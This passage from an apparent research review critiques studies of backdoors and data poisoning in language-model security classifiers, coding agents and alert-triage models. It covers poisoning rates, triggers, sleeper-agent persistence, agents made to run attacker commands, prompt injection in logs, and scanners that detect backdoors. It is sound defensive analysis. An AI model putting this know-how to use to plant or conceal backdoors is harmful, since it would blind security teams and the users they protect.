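A more convincing test would need few extra measurements, most of them on the same two models.

| Measurement | Targeted backdoor | Model that dismisses everything |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen user's malicious alerts labelled harmless | Nearly all | All |
| Other users' malicious alerts labelled harmless | About as many as with a clean model | All |
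| Harmless alerts wrongly flagged | About as many as with a clean model | None |
| Label after putting the chosen user's name into another user's malicious alert | Usually changes to harmless | Stays harmless |

Karlsen and Eilertsen report only the first of these. The last would be the most informative, because the two alerts would differ only in the name. Trying many other names would also help show whether the model had learned to trust any unfamiliar user. The researchers would need to repeat all of this over several training runs, with fewer mislabelled alerts.

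Other poisoning research has had similar gaps. *PoisonForge* (2026) is a benchmark for attacks that bias a model's output on one kind of task, such as summarising text. It reports that several earlier studies of such attacks did not check whether the planted behaviour spread to other tasks.

*An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (Tang and Li, 2025) uses the term "data poisoning" for a test in which nobody tampers with the training data. Tang and Li fine-tuned two older language models, GPT-2 and BERT, as spam filters, training each filter on one public collection of messages and testing it on another. This is a useful test of how a filter handles unfamiliar mail, but it can't show what an attacker could do by altering the training data.

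*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* introduces a benchmark with better test data for triage, based on recorded activity from computers and networks, with the attacks marked. The model has to look up evidence in the SIEM before it decides about an alert. A backdoor name that determines the verdict on a one-sentence alert might have less effect when the model has also read the surrounding log entries.

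### Classifiers that answer "safe" or "unsafe"

The later experiment with the best controls included the same two models but did not use security alerts. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models for testing detection methods. They trained some to read a message and answer with one word, "safe" or "unsafe". The backdoor was supposed to make the model call a harmful message safe whenever the message contained the trigger.

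The training data for these classifiers included harmful messages without the trigger, correctly labelled unsafe. A model that called everything safe would have got all of those wrong. Hughes and colleagues also trained a matching clean model for each set-up, leaving out only the poisoned examples, and tested the backdoored models on harmful messages without the trigger. These are the results for the most effective backdoor in each model:

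| Model | Harmful messages called safe, with the trigger | Harmful messages called safe, without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 100% | 13% |
| Qwen3 4B | 100% | 1% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 100% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 70% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% | 8% |

The right-hand column shows that all six models could still recognise most harmful messages, so the high figures in the middle column do not come from models that call everything safe. The alert experiment lacks this kind of figure.

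Llama 3.1 8B was the exception, with backdoors that worked only 2–15% of the time, even though most of the models in the benchmark trained on data with a 10% poisoning rate, slightly higher than in the alert experiment. Karlsen and Eilertsen had reported a 100% success rate for the same model. The two experiments differ in too many ways, including the trigger and the output layer, to contradict each other. Still, the lower rate is what one might expect if the earlier result came from a model that had learned to dismiss everything, because the benchmark's correctly labelled examples without the trigger penalized that shortcut.

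Qwen3 4B apparently learned to react to almost any addition in the trigger's position, not just to the trigger. In the table, its backdoor has a 100% success rate with the trigger and only 1% without it. But when Hughes and colleagues tried thousands of random tokens (words or pieces of words) in place of the trigger, 97% of them also changed Qwen's label to safe. With OLMo, 22 of the random tokens worked better than the trigger.

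The results for the remaining three models were clearer. The planted trigger was highly effective, and the matching clean models had no comparable outlier. For Gemma, the paper gives 70% in one place and at least 83% in another. These results are good evidence that a language model with a one-word output can learn a specific trigger, although most attackers would find it hard to achieve a 10% poisoning rate.

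A backdoor triggered by any odd string has drawbacks for the attacker. Such strings are common in security logs, so a model that dismissed every alert containing one would soon start to miss other people's attacks. The SOC might discover some of those attacks by other means and replace the model.

Other names can similarly trigger a backdoor trained on one name. In another part of the benchmark, Hughes and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to stop refusing harmful requests that mentioned a certain American politician. Two other politicians' names then also worked as triggers, up to 97% of the time. If a triage model generalised like this, a backdoor meant for one user might also cover that user's colleagues, which is another reason to test more than one name.

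### Vulnerability detectors

A vulnerability detector is another kind of security classifier, which decides whether a piece of source code contains a security flaw. In *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*, Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2026) poisoned detectors based on CodeBERT, an older and much smaller language model for code. They wanted the detectors to label vulnerable code harmless whenever it contained one of five kinds of trigger.

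As a baseline for judging the attack, an unpoisoned detector was tested on the same inputs. It made the same mistake 51–63% of the time, depending on the trigger. Its accuracy was only about 63%, and poisoning changed that by no more than 0.6 percentage points on average.

The training set had 21,854 examples. When the researchers poisoned 0.5% of it, or about 109 examples chosen at random, the attack success rate was 85–99%. At 0.1%, or about 22 examples, it was 54–61% for four of the triggers and 89% for the fifth. The four lower rates were at most seven percentage points above the unpoisoned detector's ordinary error rate, and one was below it, so they show little effect from the poisoning.

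The baseline also changes the meaning of the higher figures. For the trigger with 85% success, the unpoisoned detector already missed 58% of the vulnerable code, so the backdoor added 26 points (calculated before rounding). If the poisoned detector still missed everything the unpoisoned one missed, the backdoor hid about 63% of the flaws that the unpoisoned detector caught. That is still a serious attack for 109 examples, but much weaker than one that hid 85% of those flaws. The malware researchers had avoided this problem by counting only the malware that an untampered classifier would catch.

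Lee and colleagues trained five detectors for each setting with randomly chosen examples, and the results varied a lot. In one setting with a 0.3% poisoning rate, the success rate averaged 84% with a standard deviation of 16 points. Small amounts of poison were more effective when the group chose the examples with its own selection method, with success rates of 61–93% at a 0.1% poisoning rate.

These results are a reason for some caution about older ones. *CodePurify* (2024), for instance, reports average attack success of about 99–100% on code classifiers at poisoning rates of 1% and 5%. Its defence reduced this to 2–44%. If a classifier already labels most vulnerable code harmless, more than half of a 99% success rate could be ordinary error.

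### Blind spots without poisoning

Clean training data does not rule out blind spots either. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, trained vulnerability detectors on untampered data and then searched for names that would change the detectors' output from "defective" to "not defective". The most effective names they found changed it for 57% of the code samples with CodeBERT, 74% with UniXcoder and 10% with CodeT5. Planted backdoors changed it for close to 100% with all three models.

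Like the text that fooled Cylance's antivirus product, these names worked even though nobody had planted them. Chen and colleagues attribute their effect at least partly to accidental associations in the training data. They had full access to the models they searched, but they also found that names that work on one model can also work on another that shares its training data or architecture. An attacker without that access might therefore search on a substitute model.

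An attacker may not need to find a weakness of this kind if prompt injection works. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026), which is about prompt injection despite its title, tested one small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, on synthetic logs containing misleading text. The model had to classify events, summarise them and recommend a response. Averaged across these three tasks, the attacks succeeded 26.6% of the time with no defence and 11.8% with the strongest defence, although a simpler defence did slightly better on classification alone.

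## Poisoned pretraining data and shared models

The security team in Karlsen and Eilertsen's scenario adopted a model that an attacker had already fine-tuned. A more careful team might fine-tune a model itself, on its own alerts, but it would still start from a model that someone else had pretrained on more text than anyone could check. The team's model could inherit a backdoor if an attacker had planted enough poisoned text in the pretraining data and the backdoor survived the later training. There is good evidence on how much poisoned text a simple backdoor requires, but the evidence on whether backdoors survive is much more mixed.

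### 250 poisoned documents

Researchers used to assume that an attacker would control a fixed percentage of the pretraining data. *Persistent pre-training poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando et al., 2024) used 0.1%. If an attack's success depends on this percentage, large models are fairly safe, because even 0.1% of their training data is a huge amount of text to write and place.

Souly and colleagues tested whether the number of documents matters instead. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Larger models got proportionally more text, about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The two smaller sizes also had runs with half and double that amount. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text at random positions and ran every combination three times. The backdoor was meant to make the model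 write gibberish after the trigger.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The researchers measured success by how much the trigger raised perplexity, which is roughly how unpredictable a text is. They considered a rise of 50 noticeable, and by the end of training the rise was more than 200.

A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens:

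| Model size | Training text | Share made up by 250 poisoned documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% poisoning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million weights | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 13 billion weights | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

One person could plausibly put 250 documents online. Placing 155,000 would take an organised campaign.

In a second experiment, the researchers resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from the halfway point and taught it a different behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and again the number of poisoned examples mostly determined the attack's success.

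Neither behaviour changes a classification. If a triage model wrote gibberish about an alert, the software that reads its answers would find no label. If that software drops alerts without a readable label, gibberish hides an attack as effectively as the label "harmless" would. If it escalates them, the backdoor draws attention to the attack. Escalating every unreadable answer would therefore remove most of the risk from this backdoor, but it would not help against a model that gives a readable but wrong label.

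### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also poisoned fine-tuning data. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless the request contained a trigger, and varied the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the dataset.

They repeated the language-switching attack on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's public fine-tuning service. At all three dataset sizes, the attack success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. That is 5–9% of the smallest dataset but only 0.05–0.09% of the largest. The group fitted a formula to these results, where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples:

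Attack success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

According to the formula, an 80% success rate takes 32 poisoned examples when the dataset size n is 1,000 and 37 when n is 100,000. Both numbers are lower than those in the experiments, and the researchers warn that other formulas might fit about as well. But the formula does show that dataset size had a weak effect, since a hundred times as much data required only five more poisoned examples.

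The number of poisoned examples needed is "near-constant" only if the training settings stay the same. With 1,000 training examples, the number needed to pass 80% attack success rose from 20 to 90 as the researchers reduced the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the weights.

If alert labels followed the same pattern, the 100 mislabelled alerts in Karlsen and Eilertsen's experiment might be enough in a far larger dataset too. They may not follow it, because a larger set of alerts would normally contain more correctly labelled attacks, which are direct counterexamples to the poison. In the Llama experiment, nearly all the extra clean data was ordinary harmless requests, and the number of harmful requests that the model learned to refuse always equalled the number of poisoned ones, so enlarging the dataset did not add direct counterexamples. In the GPT-3.5 experiment,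 however, every clean example was a direct counterexample that showed the model answering English in English, and adding more of them hardly helped.

### Agents that run an attacker's command

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether poisoned pretraining data could make an AI agent download and run an attacker's script whenever a trigger appeared in its input. That behavior is more useful to an attacker than gibberish, which is easy to teach and measure.

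The researchers trained models with the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen3 from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens of web text. At the main poisoning rate of 0.1%, 100 million of those tokens were poison, or about 500,000 short documents. After pretraining, the researchers used only clean data. They fine-tuned each model on example answers, trained it to prefer safer answers, and then taught it command-line tasks through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts.

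One trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to insert, and the other was a family of ordinary file paths that included a certain company's name. The path trigger is more worrying for a SOC, because alerts often contain file paths and an intruder might not need to add anything odd. It also worked on paths that had not appeared in the poisoned documents.

With the file-path trigger, the paper gives a success rate of 92.7% for the largest model after all the clean training. That number needs some care. For each test prompt, the researchers generated 32 answers and counted the prompt as a success if any one of them contained the attacker's command. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026) (roughly, "Are larger AI models easier to poison?"), rightly warns readers that 92.7% is not the chance of success in a single run. The paper's appendix gives that figure too:

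| Trigger | Model size | At least one success in 32 answers | Success per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| File path | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

These figures are averages over three training runs, whose results varied widely. For the 4-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger, success per answer ranged from 37% to 62%. The figures also come from the more effective of two ways of writing the poisoned documents. The other way produced 3.2% where this one produced 92.7%.

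Hu and colleagues defend their counting rule by arguing that an agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for an agent that can run commands, but the per-answer column is a better guide for alert triage. A triage model usually labels each alert once, and an intruder who sets off several alerts wants the model to dismiss all of them. If an intrusion raised five alerts and the model dismissed each with an independent probability of 50.9%, it would dismiss all five only 3.4% of the time. The real figure could be much higher, because alerts from one intrusion tend to look alike and the model might treat them alike.

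The controls also lacked software setup requests without the file-path trigger. The poisoned models almost never produced the command on ordinary command-line tasks, and clean models never did, so the poison clearly caused the behaviour. But the prompts with the file-path trigger asked for software setup, and at least some asked for a remote setup script. For the rare-string tests, the researchers had deliberately removed requests to download or install anything. The paper therefore doesn't show how often a poisoned model would run the attacker's script if a similar setup request named a different company's path. The different requests may explain part of the large difference between the two triggers.

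Ordinary testing would not have exposed the backdoor. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, against 58.3% for a clean model. Testing the pretrained model with the trigger could also have been misleading, because the backdoor was much weaker before fine-tuning. The share of prompts on which the backdoor succeeded at least once rose from 30% to 92% when clean fine-tuning taught the model to follow instructions in the right format.

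### Does model size matter?

Souly and colleagues found that model size made almost no difference to vulnerability, while Hu and colleagues found that larger models were much more vulnerable. The two results are easier to reconcile than they seem.

In the main experiment by Hu and colleagues, every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens with the same poison. Souly and colleagues also kept the poison fixed, but they trained larger models on more clean text. If a larger model learns more from each poisoned document but more clean text weakens the effect, the attack's success rate would rise with model size in the first design and might stay level in the second. Souly and colleagues suggest a similar explanation.

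Hu and colleagues also ran a few models in which the text grew with model size, as in Souly's design. They used the rare-string trigger and 50,000 poisoned documents each time:

| Model size | Training text | Prompts with at least one success in 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion tokens | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion tokens | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion tokens | 0.8% |

The rows show no steady trend in either direction. Each is a single run, and repeated runs elsewhere in the paper varied so much that the differences between rows could easily be due to chance. The claim that larger models are more vulnerable has good support for models of up to 4 billion weights when the amount of training text is fixed. When the text grows with the model, as it generally does in practice, there is too little evidence on agent backdoors to tell whether the claim holds.

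The two studies differ more clearly on how much poison is enough. With 250 documents, Hu and colleagues got no successes after the later training at any of the three model sizes. Their documents were much shorter than Souly's, about 200 tokens each, so token counts make a fairer comparison. With 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the attacker's command at least once for 1.4% of prompts, and in 0.07% of answers. Souly's models reliably produced gibberish after training on slightly fewer poisoned tokens. The difference might be due to the harder behaviour, the rarer opportunities to show it, or the later training, which Souly's gibberish models did not have.

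The threat from the open web depends on whether an agent backdoor takes a fixed number of documents or a fixed share of the training corpus. If the number is fixed, even 500,000 documents would be a tiny part of a modern corpus. If it takes 0.1% of the corpus, an attacker would need about 50 million documents of about 200 tokens each for a corpus of 10 trillion tokens. Some attackers may be able to manage even that. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would poison about 0.27% of one widely used open dataset.

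### What later training removes

In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) altered the weights of pretrained language models so that a backdoor would remain after someone else fine-tuned them. They tested classifiers for sentiment, toxic comments and spam, and found that a keyword chosen by the attacker could control the verdict. The attacker needed only limited knowledge of the victim's data and training procedure. Of the work on persistence described here, this is the closest to alert triage, because the models output a label and one task was detecting malicious messages. But the models were small by current standards, and the attacker prepared the weights directly for a particular kind of task, which gives far more control than putting documents on the web.

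Four years later, in *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether safety training would remove backdoors from a much more capable model. They fine-tuned Claude models to misbehave after a trigger, for instance by inserting security flaws into code. The backdoors could survive standard safety training, and they were more persistent in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Microsoft cites this result as a reason to develop other defences. However, Souly and colleagues point out that Hubinger's group planted its backdoors after pretraining and found fine-tuning on good example answers to be the most effective remedy, especially for smaller models.

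When Zhang's group poisoned pretraining data, the backdoors that made models output gibberish survived later training, but most of those meant to make models comply with harmful requests did not.

Souly and colleagues found that clean training weakened their backdoors, at a speed that was hard to predict. In the language-switching experiment, they continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor faded slowly, in a way that depended on how the poison had been spread through the training data. In one run, the model at first sometimes reacted to strings that merely resembled the trigger. Clean training soon corrected that, but the reaction to the real trigger faded much more slowly. A little clean training may therefore make a backdoor harder to find before weakening it. In the fine-tuning experiment with Llama, 100,000 further clean examples reduced the attack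 success rate to almost zero.

Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked faster. Training the language-switching models on about 100 German questions with English answers, none containing the trigger, reduced the attack success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%. A similar procedure brought it close to zero in Pythia. Hu and colleagues cite this study among those in which pretraining backdoors survived fine-tuning, but its appendix reports that they did not.

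The results may conflict because clean training removes a backdoor mainly when it teaches the opposite of the planted behaviour. Souly's German questions taught the opposite, while the agents' later training taught them to use a command line and did little to discourage a particular download. This is only a guess, since the studies also differ in model, behaviour and amount of poison.

If it is right, a SOC that fine-tunes on its own alerts has an advantage, because every correctly labelled attack trains the model not to call attacks harmless. But the advantage may be small if the backdoor protects only some attacks. In the Jigsaw Puzzle experiments on Android malware, adding correctly labelled samples from the protected malware family barely weakened the backdoor.

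### Shared models and datasets

An attacker who publishes a finished model doesn't need poisoned web pages to end up in someone else's training corpus. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists public model hubs such as Hugging Face as a route for backdoored models. The survey also cites work by Wan and colleagues in which as few as 100 poisoned examples in an instruction-tuning dataset, which teaches a model to follow requests, let an attacker manipulate the model's predictions. According to Souly and colleagues, the attack made the model treat chosen words or phrases as negative. That is closer to giving an alert the wrong security label than producing gibberish is.

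In November 2026, Microsoft published two warnings about this supply chain within days of each other. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how its researchers turned a capable agent into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units that make up the model. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that the technique, called Lazarus, needs no retraining. A model can therefore be poisoned without any poisoned training data, so a supplier's proof that its data is clean would not show that the model's weights are clean. Microsoft also reports that AI agents could find such edits, one of several approaches to scanning downloaded models.

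The other warning, *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), concerns coding agents. It describes how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can trigger malicious activity, including running an attacker's code. This description of what poisoning makes possible is not evidence that anyone has done it to a real victim.

Three of the people behind that post also worked on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a detailed study. The researchers fine-tuned two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion weights, so that a trigger in a file or tool result would make a coding agent carry out a harmful action, such as deleting the user's work. They then used a short round of reinforcement learning to restore the models' coding ability. The imagined attacker would publish the poisoned model as an ordinary improved one. The researchers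 poisoned the models themselves and tested them on copies of public software projects, so this too is a laboratory demonstration and not an observed attack.

The attack succeeded in 84–95% of trials on unfamiliar projects at the higher of two poisoning rates, and in 33–63% at the lower. After the reinforcement learning, the highest success rate was 96.2%. The paper gives the poisoning rates as 50% and 25% of the clean data, or about 25% and 17% of the final training set. Rates this high are feasible for someone who controls the whole training process, but not for an outsider who contributes a few examples.

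Syros and colleagues' results only partly support their argument that a poisoned model can beat the original on benchmarks, which would give people a reason to adopt it. The 4-billion-parameter model's score on a set of terminal tasks rose from 31.0 to 35.6, but its score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, fell from 42.9 to 40.9. The 9-billion-parameter model scored below the original on both, unless the tasks on which it ran out of time are excluded. A team that compared several benchmarks might have noticed a loss but would have had no particular reason to suspect a backdoor.

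The backdoor got weaker when the surrounding software differed from the software in the training examples. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the backdoor's success rate was 97% in the original coding tool, 74% in a similar one and 37% in a third that ran commands in a different format. The researchers also built a version that worked in one coding tool but never in another. A SOC that tests a downloaded model outside its real pipeline could therefore miss a backdoor even if the test includes the trigger.

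The trigger also appeared in the poisoned models' written reasoning before they acted on it. When the researchers left this out of the training examples, the backdoor's success rate on unfamiliar projects fell to 1% or less. An attentive reader of the reasoning might therefore notice the backdoor, but normally nobody reads it when a classifier runs without human review. A classifier that outputs only a label has no written reasoning, and it is unclear whether a backdoor in it would generalise as badly as it did when the trigger was left out of the reasoning, or whether a backdoor that only changes a label can generalise without that step.

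### From a poisoned model to an alert classifier

A downloaded model would give a SOC a blind spot only if the planted behaviour affected the label. A backdoor that makes an agent run a command is no use to an attacker when the program can only answer "malicious" or "harmless". If the classifier has a newly added output layer, as Karlsen and Eilertsen's models do, poison from pretraining would have no direct way to choose between the two answers. It could still affect the label if the model had learned to treat the trigger as a general sign of safety and the new layer learned to use that association. Kurita's results with spam suggest that this is possible in principle, but it would be much harder to arrange for an attacker who poisons web text long before anyone has designed the classifier.

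The backdoor would also have to survive fine-tuning on alerts, including correctly labelled attacks. The trigger would then have to reach the model intact in a real alert, which ordinary file paths or user names are more likely to do than rare strings. Finally, the model would have to respond to the trigger reliably, since one escalated alert may be enough to expose an intrusion.

None of the pretraining studies discussed here tested whether a backdoor carries through to a classifier of security alerts. Souly's models wrote gibberish or German, and Hu's ran commands. Karlsen and Eilertsen tested alerts, but they poisoned the fine-tuning stage and did no clean training afterwards. Kurita's group tested most of the path from poisoned model to alert classifier in 2020, but used spam instead of alerts and much smaller models. A direct test would fine-tune a poisoned model and a matching clean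 one on the same untampered alerts, then compare their recall on malicious alerts with and without the trigger. Until someone reports such a comparison, a SOC has reason to treat an inherited backdoor as possible, and as more likely to come from an untrustworthy supplier's security model than from poisoned documents on the web.

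## Searching training data and model weights for a backdoor

A SOC can check a model for an inherited backdoor before deploying it. If the SOC has the model's weights, it can search them for signs of a trigger. If it plans to fine-tune a model on data that outsiders could have tampered with, it can screen the data first, as RONI did for spam filters. Most tests of these methods use backdoors that make a model write whole phrases or faulty code, but a backdoor in a triage model may change only one word of its output.

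### Signs of a backdoor in poisoned models

In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that the scanner relies on three properties they observed in poisoned models.

Poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them. A chat model given only the marker that normally opens a user's turn will make up a question and answer it. When prompted this way, poisoned models often reproduced their poisoned training examples, including the trigger. On average, between 42% and 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the type of model and the backdoor.

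A trigger also changes how the model processes its input. Language models use attention to set how much weight each token gives to the tokens before it. In the poisoned models, the trigger's tokens gave weight mostly to each other, and the rest of the prompt gave little weight to the trigger. The output also became more predictable, because a model that has learned to answer the trigger with a fixed phrase will give that phrase even when the prompt has many possible answers, such as a request for a poem.

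Finally, the trigger need not be exact. In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, one of the trigger's five tokens set off the backdoor about half the time, though other models were stricter. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that substitute words could activate a backdoor, and Hughes and colleagues saw the same in some of their "safe or unsafe" classifiers. This makes scanning easier, because part of the trigger may be enough to expose the backdoor.

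### From leaked text to a working trigger

The scan has four steps.

1. Give the model the opening marker 510 times, with different settings for how it chooses its words, and collect the outputs.
2. Group similar outputs and take the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, put each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, and score its effect on the model. Keep the ten most suspicious.
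4. Put each of the ten in front of a larger set of prompts and check whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

For a backdoor that produces a fixed phrase, the score in the third step is

L = 0.2A + 0.6E + 0.2D

A is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate. E is the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions, which measures the model's uncertainty, plus small penalties for candidates that only make it stop or repeat itself. D is the scaled log-probability of the answer the model would have given without the candidate. A real trigger should lower all three, so the candidates with the lowest scores are the most suspicious.

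The fourth step uses 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. If a candidate makes the answers much more alike, the scanner reports a backdoor.

The defender needs the model's weights to run the scanner, but doesn't need a clean copy or have to train a model. The scanner therefore can't examine a model that a company offers only through an online service.

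### One backdoor in 41 models

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 47 backdoored models with up to 14 billion weights. The backdoors made 41 of the models repeat a short hostile phrase, and the scanner found a working trigger in 36 of these (88%). The other six had backdoors that made them write insecure code, and the scanner succeeded on five. It flagged none of the 13 clean models.

In three of the five misses on the hostile phrase, the scanner picked fragments of the phrase instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the recurring strings from the second step.

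These are good results, but the test was narrow. All 41 models had the same trigger and the same phrase. The researchers made 39 of them from five base models by varying the fine-tuning method and the random seed. The 88% therefore shows how reliably the scanner finds this one backdoor, but is much weaker evidence of how reliably it finds others.

The researchers also replaced half of the training examples with poisoned ones, so each of those 39 models had about 1,300 examples of the backdoor to memorise. Souly and colleagues needed fewer than 100 poisoned examples to plant a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo. It is unclear whether a model poisoned with so few examples would leak its trigger as readily.

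The false positive rate is also uncertain, because even with no false alarms on 13 models, the true rate could be as high as about 20% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The published figures for clean models also cover only the hostile-phrase version of the final test, and one clean model came close to the threshold.

The paper says the method assumes no knowledge of what the backdoor does. This is true of obtaining the leaked text, but less so of the later steps. For the backdoor that produces insecure code, the researchers changed the weights in the score to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, used coding prompts, and replaced the similarity test with a program that looks for security flaws. A defender who used only the version built for hostile phrases might miss the insecure-code backdoor. The researchers suggest users could design further tests for other behaviours.

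An outside experiment casts some doubt on how widely models leak. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by an obsessive way of writing about a fictional franchise, with no fixed trigger string. Of 512 short texts sampled from the model without a question, only one related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. This rate is far below the 42% figure, though the experiment tested only the scanner's premise and not the full scan, which samples in more varied ways.

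Microsoft's researchers acknowledge they studied mainly fixed triggers. They did not test an adaptive attacker, who they expect could make the trigger harder to reconstruct. The Microsoft announcement adds that the scanner works best when the backdoor has a fixed output, and recommends it as one of several defences. The scanner also assumes that the backdoor came from fine-tuning on poisoned examples. A model backdoored by editing its neurons, as TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* reported in November 2026, has no such examples to leak.

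### Would the scanner work on one-word labels?

The tests did not include a backdoor whose only effect is a one-word label. Some steps of the scan would probably carry over to a triage model better than others.

The first step requires a model that writes text. If a SOC has replaced the model's output layer with one that can only choose between two labels, as Karlsen and Eilertsen did, the model can't reproduce its training text. A model that classifies alerts by writing a word such as "harmless" could still be made to reproduce old alerts. But alerts share field names and standard phrases, so the most frequent strings might come from the alert format rather than a trigger.

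The entropy signal would probably be weaker. On most alerts, an untampered classifier already assigns a fairly high probability to one answer, so a trigger can't raise that probability much.

The attention signal may even be reversed in a classifier. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that attention concentrated heavily on the trigger in some parts of backdoored versions of BERT, an older model often used for classification. Microsoft's score, by contrast, treats low attention from the prompt as suspicious. The findings don't contradict each other, because BERT reads text in both directions and the scanner's models read only from left to right. But anyone adapting the scanner to a classifier would have to check which pattern applied.

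The final step would be easier for triage because a SOC knows which error it fears. It could insert each candidate trigger into known malicious alerts and count how many labels change to harmless, which is simpler than checking code for security flaws.

Having few possible outputs also makes trigger inversion, an older approach, more practical. It works backwards from an output to find an input that reliably causes it. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that it may work for classifiers with a few classes but is difficult to use on models that can produce any of tens of thousands of tokens. But clean classifiers have accidental triggers too, like the variable names that changed the verdicts of untampered vulnerability detectors. Trigger inversion would also find those, and the SOC could not tell from the results whether anybody had planted them, although it would want to know about them in either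 case.

A backdoor's trigger can be hard to find even when the unwanted behaviour is known. Qin, Hua and colleagues started with knowledge of the behaviour and tried to identify triggers defined by meaning, such as a statement that it is a certain year, rather than by a fixed string. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes another scan, which ranks every token in the vocabulary by a statistic computed from the weights alone. Because it never runs the model, it might suit a classifier that can't generate text. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. However, the models had only about 360 million weights each, and the method was less reliable against adaptive attackers.

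### GradSentry: how an example would change the model

A SOC that fine-tunes its own model can also search for poisoned examples before training on them. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this by calculating how each example would change the model.

During training, each example produces a gradient, a table of the adjustments to the weights that would bring the model's answer closer to the example's. GradSentry computes this table for the model's output layer, one example at a time. It then breaks the table down into separate directions of change and measures how evenly the change is spread among the 16 largest:

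H = −(Σ pⱼ log pⱼ) / log 16

Here pⱼ is the share of the change that lies along direction j. H is 0 if the whole change lies in one direction and 1 if it is spread evenly over all 16. Zhao and colleagues argue that an ordinary example mostly reinforces what the model already does, which takes few directions. They argue that a poisoned example's change is more spread out because it must preserve the normal answer and also teach the link between trigger and response. GradSentry discards examples whose H is above a cut-off, which it sets at the gap between the two groups of scores, or at 0.7 if it finds no gap.

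The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on four question-answering datasets of 3,401 to 5,000 examples, using four kinds of trigger and a poisoning rate of 10%. The backdoor added a phrase with a malicious link to the end of an answer. Without a defence, the attack success rate was 50–99.5%. GradSentry caught every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger, and the success rate fell to zero. It also caught every poisoned example at poisoning rates from 1% to 90%, while two clustering-based methods did much worse at the lowest and highest rates.

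On one dataset, 42–46% of the examples that GradSentry discarded were clean, or 8–10% of all the clean examples. On the other three datasets, it discarded few clean examples. When the data contained no poison, it kept 97% of the examples on average, and 89% on the worst dataset. The calculation takes 20–50 milliseconds per example, so 100,000 old alerts would take about half an hour to an hour and a half.

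Zhao and colleagues also tried one adaptive attack, which GradSentry caught completely, and they limit their claim of robustness to attacks of that kind.

They did not test poisoned examples in which only the label is wrong, and the method's own mathematics suggests that it would fail on them. The gradient of the output layer is a sum with one term for each token:

G = Σ (pₜ − yₜ)hₜᵀ

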